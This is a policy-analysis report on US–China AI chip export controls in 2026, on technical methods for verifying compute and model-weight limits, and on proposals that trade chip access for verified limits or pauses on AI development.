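| A buyer that rents out the chips does not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission | An assurance that the exporter obtains from the buyer | China |

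American officials can easily check the conditions on the chip's performance and on supply to American customers, but the conditions that protect American security depend on what happens later in Chinese data centres. The bureau promises to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule specifies no inspections inside China. American officials could request end-use checks under the 2004 understanding, but China's commerce ministry would schedule them.

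The condition on trained models comes closest to a control on AI itself. It restricts who may receive a model's weights but not which models the buyer may train. A buyer could also copy the weights without the exporter knowing.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". It argues that once chips are in China, the buyer can pass them on, and that a shell company can hide the real buyer. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei, which is on an American blacklist, had probably used the company Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. The rule also relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen and report their remote customers, although Chinese law obliges these companies to assist the military and security services. Even an honest buyer might supply the military. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center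 for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies that reported no state ownership.

CNAS opposes the sales, and its case is stronger on remote use than on diverted hardware. Tens of thousands of AI chips are hard to hide because they need a large building and a lot of electricity, and a company that diverted them would risk its future supply. Location checks might also catch some diversion. But an approved buyer could run military work on chips in its own data centre without outsiders seeing anything unusual.

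The volume cap is easier to enforce but generous. CNAS estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, about 85 percent of them to American customers, so China could buy up to 850,000. Including a similar chip from AMD would bring the total to nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, close to the total computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The administration could also change the cap at any time.

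The laboratory tests have a second purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but CNAS thinks that sending the chips through an American laboratory may let the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. A test that only the seller controls can also make a rival less willing to buy. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the detour through the laboratory heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors.

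### Why few H200s reached China

China limited its own purchases more tightly than the American cap did. By January, according to reports that CNAS cites, customs officers had told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. By mid-May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none.

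In July an American official disclosed that deliveries of H200s to China had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Sales then picked up, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2 percent of its revenue. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

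On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Huang had lobbied for the sales.

Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that companies wanted more than their government would admit. Similarly, CNAS notes that Chinese AI companies describe the shortage of chips as their main bottleneck.

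Beijing's reasons are fairly clear. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that American controls help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips, so it will tolerate them unless Washington suddenly tightens them. The Fudan analysis adds that accepting the revenue share and the tests could look like recognising American authority over the supply chain. CNAS suspects China was also bargaining, since it kept some leverage for the coming summits by never publishing a formal ban.

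This complicates any plan to exchange H200s for a security commitment, because only the Chinese government can make that commitment and it has been turning the chips away.

### The rule on rented compute

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

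The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule's licensing threshold equals the maximum power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. Operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products on shopping sites and posts on social media.

American officials can check compliance here more easily than inside China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. The data centre's operator is usually in a third country and wants more American chips, so it has a reason to cooperate. Front companies remain a problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's authority is also open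 to challenge, because it earlier asked Congress for a law on the subject.

Rented compute would also suit conditional access better than exported chips do, because the hardware stays outside China and the operator can cut off a customer at once. The US government could now offer licences for rented compute in a bargain, as it can for chips, but it has not yet named any commitment it would accept from China in return for a licence. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

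### Controls on models

American restrictions on AI models have fallen mainly on American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some models, but nobody enforced that part either, and the November rule formally repealed it. In 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and kept them off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes these steps as part of a secret licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

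That system exempts Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. The administration reportedly considered acting against such models but met resistance from American technology companies. The administration also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusation is right, even access over the internet is only partly reversible, because an American company can close a Chinese customer's account but the customer keeps what its own model has learned.

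In October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps, and it would exempt technology already public through open-source releases. Both governments may therefore soon be able to grant or withhold model licences as part of a bargain, though neither has proposed such a trade.

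### The 2026 talks on AI

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue then lapsed until Trump and Xi revived it in 2026.

The presidents agreed in Beijing in May to restart the talks but signed nothing on AI. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Bessent expected that dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not publicly explained who would staff the channel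 or what would happen after an alert.

The most specific commitment came when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi called for the two countries to ensure "that AI remains under human control".

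Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It would be extremely hard to verify, because satellites can show that an attack took place, but not whether an officer weighed the decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Both armed forces probably give up little under the pledge for now, because neither is known to want machines to start major operations alone. Like the promises of 1933, the pledge has no agreed judge and no penalty for breaking it.

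### Did anyone tie chips to these commitments?

Neither side publicly linked chip controls to the AI talks. The US trade representative said after the May summit that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Trump first said the same, then said that the subject had come up and that "something could happen on that". In November Bessent insisted that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". The rule on rented compute, which the Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. By that account, Bessent's department worked on both the chip restriction and the AI talks, and he presented them as separate matters.

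No American or Chinese official has named a promise about AI that China made in return for the H200 sales. Private understandings are possible, though. Trump announced the sales less than six weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, so they may have been partly a gesture of goodwill.

Chinese commentators do see a connection between chips and the AI talks. The Fudan analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity." In a post that many observers read as setting out Beijing's conditions, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and to apply any rules equally to American companies. From that standpoint, the chip controls are evidence that Washington uses safety to hold China back. Relaxing them might make talks easier even if no written agreement linked the two.

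The larger obstacle is that neither government has offered to slow down. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause, saying that China would not pause. Beijing called a slowdown proposal from the AI industry fearmongering, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Each government can point to the other's refusal, so talks on pacing have not advanced to what either side would receive in return.

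### How much leverage is left

Chips still give Washington considerable leverage. In January 2026 CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year, less than half of what the American cap would have allowed China to import. The estimate was an average of two forecasts that were far apart, and CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China solved its shortage of fast memory. Bessent said in November that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", although he had an obvious interest in saying so. According to the Fudan analysis, Chinese designs made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. American controls had partly closed that market to foreign competitors, so this share is weak evidence that Chinese chips are as good as foreign ones.

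The gap in models is much smaller. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, according to Stanford University figures in the Fudan analysis. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. Such comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true American lead is probably somewhat larger.

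Chinese developers have kept close to their American rivals with fewer chips by engineering efficiently, renting chips abroad and, if American accusations are right, distilling American models. The November rule targets the rentals. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. If that is accurate, a licence to rent chips abroad may soon be worth more to China than a shipment of H200s.

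Washington also withholds Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Beijing might find them harder to refuse, but offering them would be riskier if a deal failed. The H200 is losing value as an offer. CNAS estimates that American computing power has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the computing power of a fixed number of H200s, as a share of the American total, would fall to about a third of its initial level after one year and a ninth after two.

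## Technical studies: can limits on AI compute and weights be verified?

The licences for H200 sales to China rely on buyers' promises about what happens inside their data centres. A deal that traded chips for limits on AI would need evidence of how many advanced chips exist, where they are, who uses them, and whether anyone has trained a model with more compute than the deal allows.

Researchers usually express such a limit as a number of arithmetic operations. If an Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years, so the limit largely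 determines how small a hidden site inspectors have to find.

### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry gives every advanced chip an identity number at the factory and records each later owner and location, much as nuclear inspectors account for fuel assemblies. New chips are fairly easy to count because few plants make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 methods, puts the number of plants at fewer than two dozen in 2023.

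Chips already sold are harder to count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has identified from public sources hold only 15 percent of the chips.

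Someone also has to check that the registry is accurate. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 5 percent of a buyer's chips were missing, a request for 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Data centres routinely replace faulty chips, so briefly giving up a few is not a great burden. A cheat could send a substitute with a forged serial number, so staff would have to examine each chip carefully.

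Checking a chip's location remotely is cheaper. An advanced AI chip holds a secret key that proves its identity. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is neither there nor on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 20 milliseconds would not rule out China, because the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away.

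A quick reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make light travel faster. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight, so inspectors may be tempted to assume ordinary internet speeds and draw a smaller circle of possible locations. A smuggler with a direct private cable could then send replies faster than inspectors assumed and make a chip seem closer than it is.

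Stealing the key would be a more serious attack, because any computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Another prototype, from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), used timing measurements to check a chip's location. It accepted the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones.

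Location checks also cannot detect a chip that is switched off or in transit. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald said that smuggled chips usually pass through a third country such as Malaysia, where a company relabels them and ships them on. The system would show only that some registered chips had never reported.

These checks are designed to find out which country a chip is in. A deal with China would allow some chips there, so inspectors would need to know which building they were in. To place a chip within 100 kilometres, a server would need the chip to sign and return its reply in under 0.7 milliseconds. The server would therefore have to be close to the data centre, in China, and both governments would have to trust it.

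### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracker

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

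The Act would reveal diverted chips but not disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch.

Opponents doubt the checks would work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls the technology brittle and untested at scale. In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply.

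On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove their chips' identity and location to American auditors. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about half a percent of the chips in Epoch AI's count. The software's users also want more chips from Nvidia, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how it would perform against a government trying to deceive it.

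### Inspecting data centres

Inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the registry and leave cameras to detect whether anyone moves the chips between visits, but they can still be fooled. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with copied labels for an inspection, after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works, and suggest using a powered-on chip's key to verify its identity.

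Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

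At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month but would need about 80 years to exceed 10²⁷. A low limit therefore requires inspectors to find sites that satellites cannot pick out. A high limit is safer, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of up to 100,000 chips, which could exceed 10²⁷ operations in under ten months.

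### Checking use and training

Inspectors also need to know who is using the chips and for what. Companies that rent out chips have some of this information in their billing records, which cover each customer's chips, hours and power use. But a customer can split its work among several providers, and an organisation that owns its chips has no provider to keep such records.

An inspector could repeat part of a declared training run to check the developer's record of it. Training changes a model's weights a little with each batch of data. The developer saves the weights at intervals, notes the data used in between, and gives the inspector a hash of each saved copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The inspector later picks an interval, repeats that part of the training from the saved weights, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

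This confirms the declared run, but the developer must also show that its chips had no time for another. If inspectors could account for 90 percent of a month of computing on 10,000 H100s, the remaining 10 percent would still be enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations.

Repeating the training also exposes the weights, so the two sides would need a computing centre that both trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Software can identify AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites 95 percent accuracy. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work.

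A simpler approach is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Ansari is more sceptical, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, so the restriction would still help for now.

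All these checks apply only to sites that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a cluster, which would give inspectors evidence without requiring a chip that both sides trust, but it does not cover undeclared compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a violator could do forbidden research at a small secret site and then use the results in a large declared run.

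### Chips that need a renewable licence

A licence built into the chip could stop a violation as well as reveal it. The regulator signs a digital permit for a certain amount of computation, and the chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. If no new permit arrives, the chip stops or slows down, in one proposal to 1 percent of normal speed. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 separate locks spread across the chip, which would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a second processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. This processor could also keep records of training and would disable the chip if anyone opened the case.

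Such licences would change how sellers could use chips as an inducement. A buyer now keeps the chips it has when supply stops. Licensed chips would lose most of their value to the buyer when the licence expired, so the seller could grant their use in stages.

But the owner holds the chip and has plenty of time to attack the lock. The American task force that studied the Intourist computer in 1974 found that Soviet engineers could reverse any affordable hardware restriction, and nobody has shown that a modern lock would resist a determined state. Millions of chips already in use have no lock.

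The political objection is at least as serious, because whoever signs the permits can shut down another country's data centres. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about claims that its chips contained tracking and remote shutdown features. Nvidia denied having any back doors. Several governments could share the power to sign, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed this in detail. Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require licences for advanced chips, so American law may require them before any agreement with China does.

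### How ready are these methods?

| Method | Ansari's rating | Other surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Needs engineering work but no basic research | Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective but new |
| Location by signal delay | The same for software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Avellar and Grunewald: highly effective and possible within about a year |
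| Data-centre inspection | Ready now | Scher and Thiergart: could begin immediately if governments allowed access |
| Records of training | Needs research | Scher and Thiergart: depends on computers that both sides trust |
| Renewable licences and guarantee processors | Needs research; remote shutdown is politically speculative | Scher and Thiergart: engineers could probably design and test one type of guarantee processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips |

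The surveys differ partly because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with smugglers and count a check as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. Ansari also considers governments that can take chips apart. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which licences need, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Scher and Thiergart's faster option avoids the second wait by adding hardware to chips already installed.

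Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites, and treat existing ideas as technically sufficient to control them. They assume inspectors have continuous access and can cut the power if doubts remain. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This is probably right, but it turns an engineering problem into a political one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

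Most of this evidence is engineering analysis or small prototypes, and none of it comes from a trial between rival governments. Ansari argues that, as with nuclear safeguards, locks can be imperfect as long as tampering leaves evidence. Under the detection condition, a deal needs only a high enough chance of catching a violation, but nobody has measured that chance for AI.

### Why weights are different

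Model weights are harder to track than chips because they can be copied without anything going missing from an inventory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. A hash can prove that two files are identical but cannot rule out a third copy. Even an inspector who watched a recipient delete a model could not certify that no copies remained.

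A supplier can therefore withdraw only hosted access. Even if it never hands over the weights, an intruder or a disloyal employee could steal them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre that inspectors monitor closely. Slow outside connections would also help, since a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave at one megabyte a second. The data centre would have to be somewhere the recipient could not seize it. That protects the supplier, but the recipient would have the same reason to fear a sudden cut-off as it does under a chip licence.

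### What weakens a compute limit

Chips made in China are the largest gap in any American-run verification system. Washington can require location checks or licences on chips that American companies design, but it has no such power over Huawei's. Counting Chinese chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories, or a Chinese registry that Americans could audit.

Smuggling means nobody knows the starting stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). Even the low figure would be enough to pass 10²⁷ operations in about 100 days if all the chips were connected. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court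 cases involved less than half a percent of its controlled products. Those cases, however, include only smugglers who were caught. The same article says a security firm found 32 banned chips on China Telecom's network but could not tell where they were.

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if nobody cheats. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A job that needs 10,000 chips today, at a site satellites can spot, would need only about 1,100 in two years and could be done in what looks like an ordinary building. Negotiators could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further below the limit, teaching it with a larger model's answers, or letting it use more compute when it responds.

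### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe consider both how hard it is to tell a technology's civilian and military uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. The more widespread it is, the more inspectors would learn about other things while checking it. Agreement is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

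Large AI data centres are easier to monitor than most software because they are industrial sites that consume power and depend on a narrow supply chain. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A ban on military use would require inspectors to tell these uses apart, and in doing so they would see commercial and military secrets.

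A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem, since inspectors can measure how much compute a run used without asking what the model is for. But it also restricts valuable civilian models, and monitoring would become more intrusive as AI spreads, because more companies and agencies would be using the monitored chips. These drawbacks favour a high limit that covers only a few very large training sites, although each side could then do more at smaller, unmonitored sites.

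## Proposals to condition AI compute or model weights on verified limits

Several researchers have designed agreements that would supply AI chips only to countries or companies that accept checks and limits. No government has adopted one, so the designs are untested in practice.

An early proposal, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, adapted Atoms for Peace to AI. Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Belfield (2024) outlined a treaty on similar lines, the Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

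Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that AI smarter than humans at every mental task would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a smaller scheme that the United States could carry out alone through its export rules.

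| | Belfield | Burga | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Countries regulate advanced AI to an international standard and track their chips | Chip makers add security features, such as location checks | Countries stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations and ban research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Benefit | Large imports of the newest chips | Sales of up to 1,700 H100 equivalents a year to each customer without a licence, instead of 200 | The other side's restraint; for countries that join later, security and access to AI infrastructure |
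| Test | A new international AI agency certifies each country | The US Commerce Department certifies each chip model, and exporters report regularly | Inspectors monitor the chips, and governments use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Response to a breach | No more chips until the country complies | The chip model loses its certification | Sanctions and visa bans, then stronger measures to disrupt the work |

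### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield proposes setting up verification before making anyone's chip supply depend on it. A chip registry could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check it at random, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips would carry location checks and other controls. Members would refuse large chip sales to countries outside the system only in the final phase.

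The plan assumes that more compute will keep producing better AI and that a few allied countries will keep control of the best chips. Belfield notes that each of the goods nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Chips are also hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date, so a country that lost access would keep its old chips but fall behind.

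This is a good reason to think of chips as a renewable inducement, at least for a country that wants to compete at the frontier. A government that only wants a capable model for its army or police could use old chips for years. Belfield judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips, but expected the new agency to start without China. The proposal therefore suits importers such as the United Arab Emirates better. It would offer China a way out of the American ban, but that offer lost some of its appeal once Washington began licensing H200s without asking for any limit on AI.

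Burga excludes China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the security features. Under the proposal, chip makers could sell more in countries where smugglers operate if their chips were harder to misuse. The Commerce Department set a precedent in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from export rules if companies encrypted it well enough. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. The proposal's higher and lower sales limits adjust an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, but the same incentive could work under other rules.

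A 2025 study of AI benefit-sharing by Claire Dennis and colleagues also considers benefits that do not involve shipping chips, including access to AI systems and a share of the money made from them. These benefits suit countries with no advanced AI developers. But those countries also have little to give up, so the benefits would mostly win their support for rules that others have to follow.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

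Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, both of which would be asked to stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a single unmonitored group of chips could do little harm.

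The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for new methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, as a sign of forbidden research.

They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose export controls against countries that do not join, and do not rule out stronger action against anyone who builds superintelligence.

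Under this plan, the two leading powers would not offer each other inducements. The plan assumes that both fear superintelligence more than falling behind, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Chips would hardly be needed as an inducement if both governments came to share that fear, and if they do not, chips are probably too small a reward for giving up the most important technology of the period. Reagan likewise refused to trade missile defence for anything Gorbachev offered.

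A halt would, however, make chips safer to supply, because inspectors would already be at the sites to check that nobody used the chips for training. Countries would still want chips, since they could keep running existing AI models.

### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its original lag because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a 12-month response window to discover the breach and act on it.

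Companies keep adding compute during the pause, and in the model it doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could close the same gap in 5.74 months. A shorter response window requires more monitoring to deter cheating. The pause fails when, for either country, the burden of that monitoring outweighs the gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, the pause fails after 18.9 months.

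| Change to the example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These numbers come from assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the military secrets that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. But the reasoning behind the shrinking window is sound, and it is a problem for long pauses. In Plan A, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

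It is also a reason not to offer chips in exchange for a pause. In the example, the response window must be at least 6.89 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so delivering enough chips to the follower would destroy the agreement.

Small deliveries would do much less damage. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, write that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China. They would let this advantage fall to about 8 or 9 to 1. At 8 to 1, China would have a quarter more compute than now. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would go about 12 percent faster. But the follower, here China, initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, so China's total progress would speed up by only about 2 percent. The effect would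 grow as the gap closed and China relied more on its own work.

### Should Washington bargain with chips?

If chips are a bargaining asset, the United States has used some of its leverage badly. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in December 2025 that Trump had already secured the trade truce when he allowed H200 chip sales to China, apparently getting nothing in return.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues for ending such sales and keeping export controls out of the talks. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, says Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the controls lifted. The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 meeting in Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. McGuire thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. China might then fear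 American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on the United States.

Gan's model supports part of this argument, since a follower that is further behind needs longer to catch up, which leaves more time to respond. McGuire is less convincing on verification. He says no agreement could be verified today, yet expects a stronger United States to detect cheating with its superior AI models. Nobody has shown that better models could find a hidden data centre. Tighter controls would also give China more reason to make its own chips, so the threat to withhold American chips might be weaker by the time talks began.

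In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they had instead proposed a shared reward, a single laboratory backed by both governments.

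They are probably right about second place. Fearon's model also suggests that one-sided agreements between equals are the hardest to enforce. But Washington's ability to threaten China is limited. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes the Brookings scholar Kyle Chan, who warns that Beijing can retaliate with rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A threat to cut off chips would be more believable than a threat to restrict trade in general, because it would hurt the United States less.

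Others oppose this kind of bargain. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026, argued that the United States should reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, as it had in 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, Brookings) proposes leaving both export controls and access to American models out of negotiations. Experts would exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, and neither country would make its own safety work depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander take this approach from Sheehan (2026), who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

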